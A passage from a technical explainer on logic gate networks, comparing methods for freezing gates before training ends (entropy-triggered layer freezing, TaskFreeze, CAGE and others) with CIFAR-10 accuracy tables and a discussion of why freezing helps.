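### Freezing gates before training ends

A program can fix some gates for good and keep training the rest, instead of switching between gates throughout training. Wang, Mao and colleagues do this layer by layer. Their program tracks the average entropy of the first layer that is still relaxed. When that entropy has stayed within 0.0005 of its moving average for 200 consecutive steps, the program replaces every unit in the layer with its argmax gate. The later layers then train on the same bits they will receive in use.

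The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two network sizes.

| When the layers become discrete | Tiny network | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| After training | 60.74% | 65.27% |
| One every 20,000 steps | 61.52% | 66.24% |
| One every 10,000 steps | 62.20% | 66.57% |
| When entropy settles | 62.92% | 66.87% |

A fixed schedule brought most of the gain on the small network, but it requires finding the right interval. Freezing also saves computation, and training ran 1.8 times as fast once four layers of a medium-sized network were discrete. In that network, freezing more layers kept reducing the discretization gap, but freezing all of them did not give the best accuracy. Wang, Mao and colleagues think freezing every layer left too little of the network free to learn, so they freeze only the convolutional layers. They also found that learning-rate schedules didn't help, and suspect that improvements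 in the relaxed network may not carry over to the discrete one.

Gerlach's method, TaskFreeze, uses the score to decide when to freeze each unit. It leaves the choice of gate to argmax, for which the score is reliable. It checks the units every 1,000 steps and freezes a unit when its smoothed score has been negative three times in a row. Gerlach compared it with freezing units when their own entropy settles, freezing layers as Wang, Mao and colleagues do, and freezing the whole network at once. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

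| Method | Compact-S | Compact-M | TreeLogicNet-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax after training | 64.63% | 67.67% | 59.29% |
| All gates at once | 66.41% | 69.26% | 60.50% |
| TaskFreeze | 66.25% | 69.34% | 60.76% |
| Unit by unit, by entropy | 64.11% | 68.47% | 59.97% |
| Layer by layer, by entropy | 64.10% | 67.67% | 60.63% |
| CAGE | 63.32% | 68.23% | 59.98% |

Freezing every gate at step 400,000 of 600,000 raised the accuracy of Compact-S by 1.8 points, far more than the variation between runs. The difference from TaskFreeze was only 0.16 points, roughly one standard error, and TaskFreeze was more accurate when freezing began at step 300,000. So predicting the effect of each gate had no clear benefit over freezing them all together. CAGE, which has no selection gap without noise, had the lowest accuracy on Compact-S.

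The layer-by-layer result also depends on whether training keeps replacing candidates during freezing. In the Compact networks, each of a unit's 16 candidates has its own pair of inputs, and training regularly replaces losing candidates with new random ones. Wang, Mao and colleagues stop these replacements when freezing begins. When Gerlach did the same, the layer-by-layer result rose from 64.10 to 65.99 percent, close to the gain they had reported.

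Gerlach suggests that networks improve because they adapt to discrete signals while training continues. But once every gate is fixed, a logic gate network has few other parameters left to adapt. Another possibility is that the last 200,000 steps of relaxed training made the discrete network worse, as extra gradient steps did in the bridge problem. Stopping relaxed training at step 400,000, rounding the network and measuring its accuracy would check this, but Gerlach doesn't report that as a separate test.
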